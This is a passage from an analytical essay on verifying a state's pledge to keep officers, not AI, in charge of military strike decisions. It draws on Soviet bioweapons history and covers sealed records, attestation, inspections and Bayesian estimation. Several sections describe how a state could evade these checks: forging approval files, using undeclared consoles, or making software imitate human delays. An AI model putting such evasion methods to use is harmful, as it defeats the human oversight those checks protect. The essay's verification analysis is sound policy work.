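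Soviet officials hid the truth even in their internal documents. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published memoranda on the outbreak. In January 1990 the foreign ministry cautiously proposed telling the West that an investigation was under way and exchanging some information. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov replied that there had been no accident at the plant. He added that an exchange would contradict earlier denials that the country had ever had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry gave way within a day.

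Sverdlovsk left bodies, medical records and a map of the wind, and outsiders still needed 15 years to settle what had happened.

### Two defectors and a president's admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. On May 14, 1990, the American and British ambassadors in Moscow protested about the programme he had described. By Leitenberg's count, senior American and British officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times over the next fourteen months. Gorbachev knew of the programme and denied it. In August 1990 his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to meet the US secretary of state with a prepared statement that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

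American and British experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious. A year later, under US pressure, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly admitted that the offensive programme had existed. In September 1992 Russia signed a statement with the United States and Britain promising access to its military laboratories. Alibek defected that autumn.

Russia never kept that promise. Davis blames a principle that the State Department had accepted in 1990, that visits should be reciprocal. Only Russia had a programme to hide, but reciprocity let its negotiators ask to enter American commercial and military sites that they knew Washington would refuse to open. They then used the refusals to argue that the United States was the one hiding weapons. The talks ended in 1996.

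After Vladimir Putin became acting president, Moscow returned to its old position that Soviet research had always been defensive. It also kept accusing the United States of running an offensive programme. Leitenberg (2021), in *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021*, lists more than two decades of such charges, which he considers false. A rival can evidently still be denouncing a pledge in public half a century after it was made, even though the other side has kept it.

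### Whether Moscow disbelieved the pledge

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former US biological weapons laboratories. Their conversion to cancer research had hardly begun, so his delegation saw them much as the army had left them. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. His own ministry ran research connected with biological weapons, though he may not have known much about it.

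KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. All the former scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed had attended such briefings. The briefings are weak evidence of what the leaders believed, because leaders who knew the claim was false would have had just as much reason to repeat it to their staff. Zilinskas thinks that the heads of the intelligence services knew it was false, and that officials below them lacked the information to object.

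Soviet leaders made their decision before the United States had finished destroying its stocks, so the destruction can't have influenced that decision much. It could have persuaded them to stop later, but by then several ministries and thousands of careers depended on the programme.

Mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival behaves as one would oneself, probably contributed. In the Soviet Union, an article about a new weapon in an official journal usually meant that the leadership approved of the idea. Soviet officers may well have drawn the same conclusion when a US Army journal published a speculative article in 1970 about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. They also suspected that Washington had moved its weapons work into universities and drug companies. The Soviet Union was doing something similar with Biopreparat, a weapons program disguised as a drug enterprise,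 and the people setting it up must have seen a similar disguise when a US weapons laboratory became a cancer institute. The evidence for mirror-imaging is moderately strong. It fits what Soviet planners later said about how they treated US technology in general, but nobody has produced a document that applies this reasoning to the 1971 decision.

**Continued defensive research** gave Moscow a better reason for doubt. Nixon had promised to limit research to defence, but the secret order that carried out his decision also allowed research into offensive techniques where defence required it. Soviet scientists did offensive and defensive work side by side, often in the same institutes, so they knew how easily one could hide the other. This helps explain why suspicion could persist, but it explains less about why the Soviet programme grew. The American projects that came closest to offensive work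 happened much later. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it, without live agents, to learn how well it worked. Officials called the test defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention.

The most striking explanation is American deception. From about 1965, the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about US chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly keeping an offensive programme. The National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971 and had it stopped by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) names Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, as one of the channels, and notes that Moscow stepped up its programme after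 receiving the messages.

The operation is well established, but its effect is not. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas contend in their history that Soviet officials apparently made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and programme managers that the deception had not affected the larger decision to violate the convention. Both claims could be true, since a false report could change how much anthrax a factory made without being the reason the factory existed. The available Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and might not mention it even if it had mattered in 1971. Polyakov's loyalty is also disputed. Volodarsky and Gordievsky report that Tennent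 Bagley, a former CIA officer, believed Polyakov was a KGB plant from the start. If so, the KGB would have had good reason to distrust whatever the Americans sent through him.

Whatever its effect, the operation was a mistake that A could repeat. One part of A's government might promise to keep officers in charge while another exaggerates A's automation to frighten B, and A's software companies might exaggerate it to win customers. Before publishing a pledge, A should find out what B is already hearing from A's agencies and companies.

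Soviet leaders may instead have believed Nixon and seen an opportunity, in which case none of these three explanations is needed. Zilinskas argues that the new weapons appealed partly because no other country would know of them or be able to defend against them. An American withdrawal made this advantage easier to get. Ovchinnikov and his allies would also have wanted their money whatever the Americans did. This reading rests mostly on interviews with scientists who didn't attend the decisive meetings, but it accounts for more of the facts than the deception does. It is also the most troubling for A, because it means B might believe a pledge completely and delegate anyway.

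A later Soviet plan supports the idea that destroying stocks was weak proof of restraint. In November 1986 the Politburo began discussing a proposal to destroy the Soviet stockpile and keep the rest of the programme. Moscow was thus prepared to make much the same sacrifice as Washington had, while continuing to cheat. That sacrifice was too small to distinguish a restrained state from a dishonest one, since a state with seed cultures and idle factories can replace its stocks.

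### The case for calling the renunciation a success

Nixon could hope to do more than persuade Moscow. The United States had opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1967 and 1968. Once it had given up the weapons, which its planners hardly wanted, it had nothing to lose from a treaty, and within three years the superpowers had agreed on the text. Nearly every country has since joined the convention, which gave Washington and London a legal basis for confronting Gorbachev and kept Moscow from openly threatening anyone with its biological weapons.

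This account of American interests is largely convincing, but it gives Nixon too much credit for the convention. Britain had proposed it before he announced the renunciation, and Moscow could sign easily because it intended to cheat and had helped to remove the inspections. The claim that the renunciation did the United States little harm also depends on there having been no war. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with the agents that the Soviet programme developed. However, keeping American biological weapons would not have made anyone immune to those agents.

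The 1969 case offers A some encouragement. If A's officers catch errors that software would miss, human judgment protects A's own soldiers and foreign civilians whether or not B believes the pledge. The pledge might also become the model for a treaty. But A should be wary of accepting a treaty without inspections in the hope of adding them later. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, and then the United States rejected it.

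### What carries over to military command

| | Biological weapons after 1969 | AI in A's command |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that B can watch | Destruction of stocks, conversion of plants | Almost none, since A can copy software before deleting it |
| Needed for a large secret breach | Laboratories, fermenters, a test range | A changed setting, or officers who stop reading |
| Permitted work that resembles a breach | Defensive research | Software that only advises |
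| Time needed to reverse the pledge | Probably months, to produce new stocks | Moments |
| Military value of what the state gives up | Low for a nuclear power | High and probably rising |

Of the problems in the biological case, suspicion of permitted work applies most directly to military command. A's pledge allows software to rank targets and draft plans, so B will know that A uses it, and B's analysts will wonder whether A's officers still decide anything. If B's own officers approve whatever the software proposes, mirror-imaging will lead its analysts to expect the same of A. The biological case suggests that even a clear rule about approvals might not reassure them.

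Physical evidence of a violation would be even harder to find with AI than with biological weapons. The Soviet Union hid a programme with dozens of sites for about 17 years, even though satellites could photograph the buildings at every site. Delegation to AI would need no new buildings. A state making this commitment also couldn't copy Nixon's most visible act. It could invite reporters to watch it erase its targeting software, but they couldn't know how many copies remained.

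A's pledge gives up more military value than Nixon's did. This makes it much more likely to fail, but keeping it would be far better evidence of restraint. Nixon's pledge survived under presidents of both parties partly because few generals wanted the weapons back, whereas A's generals will want faster decisions. But Moscow learned little about American restraint from the destruction of weapons that the Pentagon hardly valued. If A still uses 80 officers a day to approve 2,400 strikes when software could do the work in seconds, it is giving up something its generals badly want. B could rely on that evidence only if it could find out that the officers were there and reading the files.

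## Letting outsiders check human decisions without exposing command secrets

B needs A's help to find out whether A's officers are present and reading the files. A could invite observers, hand over staff lists or deposit evidence about its strikes with a neutral body. But an observer who learns enough to be convinced may also learn how to attack A.

### What A would have to prove

A would have to prove that a person decided on each planned strike, that the person had the time and information to judge it, and that no automated channel can order a strike without a person.

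A person's decision leaves traces, such as a login, a signature or video of someone at a console. The state making the commitment could forge these, but inspectors would at least have something to examine.

It is harder to prove that the officer had time and information. A log can record that a file was open for 19 minutes and which images were on the screen, but not whether the officer studied or understood them.

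The absence of an automated channel is the hardest to prove, because A would have to rule one out on every computer that can send an order. Inspectors who found none on 50 computers could still miss one on the 51st. They may not be able to check even one computer. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) concede in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that verifying the absence of an autonomous option in software is "virtually impossible", and that states would find such checks far too intrusive.

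In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) examines a similar promise from a company whose AI agent sends emails, that "a person approves every external email". To make this checkable, the company has to specify the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle the matter and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A's redrafted pledge specifies most of this, but A itself writes all the records. Zhao proves, in a simple model, that an auditor who has only records written by the audited party can never confirm such a claim. A could leave out a strike that software approved, and the remaining records would look the same. Refuting the claim is much easier, because even if A carries out 7,200 strikes in a month, one proven exception is enough.

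### Observers, staff lists and interviews

A could invite officers from B or a neutral state to watch an exercise. The visitors could plant their own false targets in the queue, as A might when testing its reviewers, and learn more than they would from a tour. But A could choose its best crew for the exercise and use different procedures in war.

States also find ways to avoid observation. Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules, a state must invite observers to exercises with at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their 2017 Zapad exercise, while Western governments estimated far more.

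Staff lists are better at disproving a pledge than at proving it. With a limit of 30 targets per officer per shift, A needs at least eight approving officers a day for 240 strikes. If its lists showed only four, it could not be keeping the pledge. A list of 20 would show only that A had enough officers to keep it, since a state that delegates the decisions to machines can still pay 20 officers to approve strikes without reviewing them. Training records have the same weakness. A certificate shows that an officer attended a course on automation bias, but not whether the course had any effect.

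Interviews could test whether the officers on the list actually review targets. Inspectors could ask ten of them separately which targets they had rejected on a certain shift and why, then compare the answers with one another and with the logs. A state that had delegated the reviews to machines would have to coach all ten to give matching answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of checking rules on large-scale AI. Three rely on people (interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence) and three on chips or devices attached to them. The paper finds that states could use interviews and whistleblowers soonest, because neither needs new technology. But it is unclear how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

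### Sealing the record of a strike

Gubrud and Altmann, two physicists who support a ban on autonomous weapons, proposed keeping evidence of each human decision and opening it only if someone had grounds for suspicion. They designed the system for a treaty, but A could adopt most of it alone if a neutral body agreed to hold the seals. It would work as follows:

1. The console stores what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave and video of the operator's hands and screen.
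2. The operator and the responsible commander each hold a physical key with an identity code. The weapon doesn't work without the keys.
3. When the operator orders an attack, a device called a "glass box", whose design is public, computes a hash of the record and notes the time.
4. The state keeps the record. Inspectors periodically collect the hashes and times.
5. A second glass box on the weapon notes when it fires. If a person gave the command, the time on the console must be earlier.
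6. If someone alleges that the weapon acted by itself, the state produces the record and inspectors check it against the hash.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash for a file of any length. Its hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. As long as nobody can construct two files with the same hash, A can't replace the file after depositing its hash. Cryptographers call the deposited hash a commitment, because it fixes the contents of the file without revealing them.

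A short record would need extra protection, because B could guess its contents. Suppose it held only the officer's number, the target's number and the time to the second. With 20 officers, 240 targets and 86,400 seconds in a day, there are about 415 million possible records, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes to find the one that matched. A can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeping that number secret until it opens the file.

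A could deposit an encrypted copy of the file instead, but the copy would contain everything B wants to know, and B might eventually decrypt it. The NSA, the US codebreaking agency, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings from frontier AI*). A hash doesn't carry this risk because it is too short to contain the file.

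Hash methods can fail too. In 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older method. A state able to do this with its strike records could prepare two versions and later reveal whichever suited it. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that AI companies have made discoveries that weaken some cryptographic systems now in use, though US agencies see no "immediate and widespread threat". A seal that must last for years should therefore combine two unrelated hash methods, so that the evidence remains reliable if one is broken.

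### A file opened after a year

Suppose A's staff propose bombing a warehouse in the third country because they believe an enemy unit stores rockets there. At 09:12 on March 3, 2027, a major opens the target's file. At 09:31 the major approves the strike, citing a drone pilot's report of rockets being unloaded. A minute later A sends a hash of the file to a depository in a neutral country, which timestamps it. B's satellites detect the explosion at 13:05.

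A year later, B learns that some of its citizens died in the warehouse and accuses A of letting software choose the target. A gives the file and its random number to inspectors at the depository. They recompute the hash, and it matches.

| What B learns | What B still can't know |
|---|---|
| The file existed by 09:32, more than three hours before the explosion | Whether its contents were true when A wrote them |
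| Nobody has changed it since | Whether A would have sealed a file for a strike it wanted to hide |
| Someone used the major's key | Whether that person was the major |
| The file was open for 19 minutes, and the minimum is ten | Whether the major read it or felt free to refuse |
| The recorded reason cites a pilot's report | Whether the software wrote the reason |

The seal prevents the easiest deception, in which A invents a respectable decision after the accusation, but a program could still fabricate a file for every strike before sealing it. In 2013, forging 19 minutes of video for each of 240 strikes, or 76 hours of video a day, would have been a huge task. AI video generators have since made it much easier, so the video that Gubrud and Altmann wanted to store is weaker evidence than it was then. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) draws the same distinction for civilian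 AI: a log can show that nobody altered a record without showing what the record establishes about oversight.

Fabrication would be riskier if inspectors could also interview the major, check the gate log and compare the file with the pilot's own records, because A would have to keep the major's account and all the records consistent for thousands of strikes.

B can also check for missing files by counting craters itself. Zhao describes an experiment in which researchers tampered with an AI agent's log 28 times by omitting or inventing entries. The agent software's chain of hashes revealed none of the changes, but a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. In A's case, the craters are the outside record. If B counts 240 targets hit and the depository holds 228 hashes, A has to explain the other 12. Those 12 may have been exempt, since the redrafted pledge doesn't cover targets found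 less than an hour before a strike. To avoid this ambiguity, A should seal files for exempt targets too and mark them as exempt.

B should choose which files A opens, because A would choose its best ones. If A had sealed no file for 24 of the 240 strikes and B picked 12 craters at random, B would have a 73% chance of finding at least one without a file. This check would not detect forged files.

Waiting a year protects A, since its aircraft and targets will have changed by then. But B would not learn until 2028 whether A had a proper file for a strike in 2027, and the crisis in which B needed to know might be over by then.

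### Hardware that identifies the software

With remote attestation, a chip computes a hash of a computer's software at startup and signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. An inspector elsewhere checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software the owner declared. A could install a program on its approval consoles that sends no order until an officer's key is in place and the file has been open for ten minutes. Attestation could then show that the consoles were running that program.

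It couldn't show that A's orders come only from those consoles. A delegating state could run the declared program in one room and its real targeting software in another. It could also tamper with the chip to extract the secret key, or give the officer's key to a clerk.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which assesses 20 mechanisms, rates attestation with commercial chips as feasible in the near term but finds that a version suited to governance still needs research and development. Baker and colleagues also expect that states will be able to circumvent both built-in chip features and external monitoring devices until there is substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one obstacle by proposing a way to record everything that enters and leaves an AI cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.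 The recordings would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used the cluster, but inspectors would still have to work out whether that use complied with the rules.

Most of this research also concerns much bigger computers than a command staff needs. Baker and colleagues consider rules on the use of thousands of AI chips for months at a time. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. Software that ranks a few hundred targets a day might well run on either.

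Even if B knew exactly which AI model A used, B wouldn't know how the model behaves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that methods for reading a model's inner workings don't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider putting a special processor in drones so that states could show each other that the drones require a human in the loop. They call the idea quite speculative. If the processor only verified the drone's settings, the state that owned the drone could stop the verification at any moment. A processor that blocked forbidden attacks would be a stronger guarantee, but the owner might replace it when war began. The other state would also have to inspect the installation without learning too much about the rest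 of the drone.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals who don't trust each other's chips fit each device with two processors, one made by each side, and have the device lock if the processors' outputs differ. This might work in a data centre, but A's generals would surely refuse to put B's processor in their drones, since a hidden flaw could ground the whole fleet on the first day of a war.

Aarne and Petrie also propose testing one in every 1,000 finished devices. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 100 compromised drones, which would be plenty for a surprise attack, the chance falls to about 10%.

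### What an inspector could tell an attacker

An inspector who spent a month in A's headquarters could give B strong evidence that officers were making the decisions. The inspector would also learn where the officers sat, when shifts changed and how long approval took. B could use this information to bomb the right building, attack during a handover or move its missile launchers before A could approve a strike on them.

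*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. In its model, an agreement is possible only if monitoring is likely enough to detect cheating to deter it, and reveals so little else that the monitoring state would not rather exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces. Suppose state B needs a 25% chance of detecting a breach by state A, but the most intrusive inspection that A can safely accept gives B a 15% chance. Then no single inspection will satisfy both states, even if both want people to stay in charge.

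Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have exposed how few supplies it had, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". But the naval powers managed to limit battleships, because spies could watch a battleship under construction and nobody had to admit inspectors.

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security service that guarded him. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. US officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. B could make the same mistake if A kept inspectors out of its headquarters for fear of an attack.

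A better solution is a check that reveals only the answer to one question. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. A could do something similar with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that sealed data satisfy a rule without revealing the data. Each day A could prove that every sealed file had been open for at least ten minutes and that no officer's key had been used to approve more than 30 targets. B would learn nothing about the targets or the number of officers. Existing methods can handle rules this simple, but the proof would be worthless if A had forged the files.

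A neutral monitor could also see everything and tell B only whether A was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and they might have good reasons not to. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq.

The model fits missiles better than software because it assumes that a state needs time to build new weapons, so a monitor can catch it before the weapons are ready. A state could delegate its decisions to software in a moment, and inspectors would probably find out only after the software had chosen its first targets.

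### Limiting conduct instead of software

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies. If a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine it closely. If it is also used throughout the armed forces and the economy, a close examination exposes many unrelated secrets.

Enriching uranium for a power station looks much like starting a weapons programme, but nuclear plants have few other functions, so states could accept intrusive inspections without exposing the rest of their forces. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. They put drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology and several others in this zone. The only arms control agreement they find there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the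 Soviet Union secretly broke.

They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. The program that ranks A's targets may differ little from one that schedules deliveries, and inspectors who examined it closely could learn how A combines intelligence from different sources.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore advise states to limit behaviour instead of capabilities, although rivals can then respond to a breach only after the damage is done. A's pledge follows this advice, since it lets A own any software and restricts only how A approves strikes. But the advice works best when other states can see the behaviour. They can see that a city was bombed but not whether a person approved the bombing, so A would still have to produce evidence from inside its headquarters.

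Limits on inspections can make such evidence safer to give. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go. A could admit a small team to one headquarters for two days and keep them out of the rooms where analysts handle raw intelligence. If the team gave short notice of its visit, A would have little time to set up a headquarters for show. Political timing may also matter. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic upheavals, such as a change of leader, can prompt states that expect deception to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

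### Whether partial checks are worth having

Sceptics can accept that all these methods work and still deny that anyone can verify human judgment. Inspectors can confirm that a major had a file open for 19 minutes, but the pledge is valuable only if the major was thinking. The sceptics' other worry is that A could use a console it never declared, which inspectors would miss even if they checked every declared one. On this view, an elaborate system of seals might be worse than nothing, because B would become less vigilant on the basis of evidence that a careful cheat could fake.

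Detecting violations may not help much either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complains that Washington is typically "loath to call out" other states' violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If A expected exposure to do it half as much harm as assumed earlier, the chance of exposure would have to double to deter it.

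The objection about the officer's mind is correct, and no foreseeable method answers it. But B doesn't need certainty. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that sealed records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together make cheating too risky for "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". The benefits are less hypothetical now that armed forces use AI to help choose hundreds of targets a day, so deterring cheating requires a higher risk of exposure than they probably had in mind. In Coe and Vaynman's model, too, monitoring never has to be perfect if a state gains more from an agreement than it would without one.

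Several weak checks can also replace one strong but dangerous inspection. Suppose interviews, sealed files and observed exercises each had an independent 10% chance of exposing secret delegation. The probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. That is slightly above the 25% chance of exposure at which a delegating state in the earlier example gains nothing by imitating a restrained one, even without any payment up front.

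The chances would probably not be fully independent, because the same officials who forged the files would coach the witnesses and choose the crew for the exercise. If a security officer sat in on every interview, the interviews would add very little to the 19% from the sealed files and exercises. B should therefore press harder for private interviews with approving officers than for another seal on the same files.

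## Estimating how far a rival has delegated command to AI

Suppose B makes the same pledge as A but refuses interviews, sealed files and observers. A's analysts have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages, B's newspapers and whatever B's forces leave behind on a battlefield. B might let drones choose their own targets while its officers plan every campaign, or the other way round, so A needs one estimate for weapons and another for command. The estimate for command, which is harder to make, should tell A whether officers or software decide how B's headquarters respond when A's forces move.

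### Nine indicators and their innocent explanations

| Indicator | What might suggest delegation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction times | Headquarters respond within minutes | Officers wrote the plan months ago |
| Tempo at night | Responses are as fast at 3 a.m. as at noon | A well-staffed night shift |
| Cut communications | Isolated units keep making new choices | Local officers have authority to act |
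| Uniform responses | Distant units react identically | Drill, and a shared manual |
| Headquarters staffing | Fewer officers handle more work | Budget cuts, purges, or staff moved elsewhere |
| Procurement | Contracts for command software | The software only advises, or never enters service |
| Exercises | Software runs a simulated battle | An experiment, or a show for visitors |
| Doctrine | Articles predict that machines will command | Ambitious authors |
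| Captured equipment | Onboard AI and no link to an operator | A person chose the target before launch |

Uniform decisions are of limited use as a sign that a rival has delegated command to AI. Older software gives the same answer to the same inputs, but a generative AI model can propose a different plan each time, so a headquarters that delegated to one might look less predictable than a well-drilled staff.

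Analysts have misread procurement before. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, interviewed former Soviet officials for the Pentagon and concluded that the Soviet defence industry had delivered more weapons than the armed services asked for, including some they did not want. US analysts had missed the industry's influence and read the build-up as a sign of aggressive intentions, according to Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Andrew Marshall, who had sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded. Still, if B buys command software, the reason may be a software company's influence in B's ministry rather than a plan to delegate command.

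The best test of whether officers or software make B's decisions is probably how B's units behave when their communications are cut. If jamming isolates a restrained brigade, it should slow down once events go beyond its standing orders. A delegating brigade with a local copy of the software may not slow down. But A has to wait for somebody to jam B's forces, and a restrained brigade with capable officers might also keep up its pace by improvising.

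### From 0.30 to 0.46

Suppose A's analysts start with a probability of 0.30 that B has delegated these decisions. They then find that B's headquarters respond to A's moves within minutes at all hours. They judge the probability of seeing this to be 0.8 if B has delegated and 0.4 if it has not.

Bayes' rule tells them how far to move. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

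new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if B has delegated, divided by its probability if B has not. Here it is 0.8 / 0.4, or 2. The old odds are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio gives new odds of about 0.86, or a probability of 0.86 / 1.86, which is about 0.46.

Two more signs of the same strength, such as uniform responses and a shrinking headquarters staff, would each double the odds again if they were independent, raising the odds to 3.43 and the probability to 0.77.

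The starting figure matters as much as the evidence:

| Starting probability | After one sign | After three independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

If one analyst starts at a probability of 0.50 because a politician has accused B, and another starts at 0.10, evidence that leaves the second undecided would bring the first close to certainty. Both should have to explain their starting probabilities.

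The ratios are guesses too, but A could improve them by experiment. It could run its own headquarters for one week with officers deciding and another with software deciding, and measure how often responses were fast in each. The results would apply to B only to the extent that B's staff work like A's, which is the assumption behind mirror-imaging.

### Three signs with one cause

The calculation that gives 0.77 treats each sign as independent evidence. But suppose B has bought better decision-support software, which drafts a response in two minutes for an officer to examine and approve. Responses would become faster and, because every headquarters would use the same program, more alike. B would also need fewer staff to prepare them. All three signs would appear even though officers still made every decision.

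If good software always produces all three signs, A has learned only that B has good software. If such software is twice as likely in a delegating state, the first sign raises the probability that B has delegated to 0.46. The second and third signs have a likelihood ratio of 1 and don't change that probability, because A would now expect them whether or not B has delegated. If they still carry a little information of their own, with a ratio of 1.2 each, the probability rises to 0.55.

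Three agencies may each report a different sign of delegation, and a minister will count three separate warnings even if the first sign made the other two likely. For each new sign, A's analysts should ask whether they would have predicted it from the last one.

They should then look for evidence that would distinguish decision support from delegation. In wartime, decoys might provide some. Suppose the country that B is bombing builds dummy rocket launchers that fool image-recognition software but a person would recognise within a few minutes. If B's officers examine their targets, B should leave most of the dummies alone. If B bombs nearly all of them, either no officer is involved or the officers aren't examining the targets, and both count as delegation. A bad batch of images could also explain the bombing, so A would want to see the same result with several kinds of dummy.

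### Hiding delegation and feigning it

If B has delegated command to AI, it can make its software wait, vary the delays so that they look human, and keep publishing articles on why human commanders are irreplaceable.

If B is restrained but wants to frighten A by seeming automated, it could keep a special crew on alert to respond very fast a few times while A is watching.

Suppose either that a delegating B has an even chance of hiding its speed, or that a restrained B has a one-in-three chance of faking high speed. A's estimate starts at 0.30 and changes as follows.

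| | Fast responses if B delegates | Fast responses if B is restrained | Estimate after fast responses | Estimate after slow responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| A delegating B may hide | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| A restrained B may feign | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

In the second row, A can no longer learn anything from response times, even slow ones that would otherwise have been quite reassuring. A should therefore give more weight to signs that B could fake only by harming itself. B can slow its answers to a border patrol with almost no harm to itself, but it would lose battles if it deliberately slowed its isolated brigades.

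Companies can feign autonomy without a government order. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes the Russian firm Kronshtadt, which from 2021 promoted a large drone that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller ones. By 2024 the large drone was still in development, and nobody has publicly confirmed that the swarm exists. Ukrainian specialists who took apart the firm's Orion drones found none of the advanced onboard computing that such AI usually needs. An analyst who relied on the company's exhibition stands would have greatly overestimated how autonomous Russian drones were.

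### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union built the best-known system for automating a military command. In the late 1970s its leaders began to fear that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, as the journalist David Hoffman told Daily Kos (2009). Their answer was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs how it was meant to work:

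1. In a crisis, the political and military leaders send a preliminary command. Until they do, the combat systems are physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. This command also authorises a reserve command post to act if certain conditions are met.
3. The post has to confirm that nuclear weapons have exploded, and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are lost.
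4. The post issues a launch order.
5. Special command missiles take off and radio the order straight to the nuclear missiles in their silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

People controlled the first step and machines carried out the last, but witnesses disagree about whether a person made the decision at the fourth.

KPBS (2009) broadcast an account in which the power to launch passed to "some junior official in a bunker". Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who interviewed people who had designed and operated the system, described a much smaller human role. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, Blair (1993) wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. On that account, the team gave at most nominal approval.

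The insiders contradict one another too. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general of the missile forces, told Hines and colleagues that sensors for light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the launch and nobody would need to push a button. He added that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he had designed the sensor trigger with his subordinates, told Hines and colleagues that it "was never realized". He said the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

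Documentary evidence supports a limited version of the story. According to Podvig, Soviet papers from the 1980s discuss switching on a fully automatic mode in a period of threat and notifying the adversary, presumably to discourage a strike on the leadership. Top leaders did not support the idea, and the papers show that the system never operated in that mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though it is not known how much freedom the crew of the reserve post had.

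The United States saw part of a Perimeter test and did not recognise it. On November 13, 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned that the first was a command missile that had radioed the launch order to the second. The flights looked unremarkable because the new element was the source of the launch order.

Eight years passed before a Soviet general described the system to a Pentagon contractor, and almost nine before Blair published an article about it. Other specialists then thought Blair's theory unlikely but not impossible, according to The Independent. James Woolsey, who was running the CIA when the article appeared, still seemed surprised in 2009. When a journalist described the system to him, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for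 Action?*

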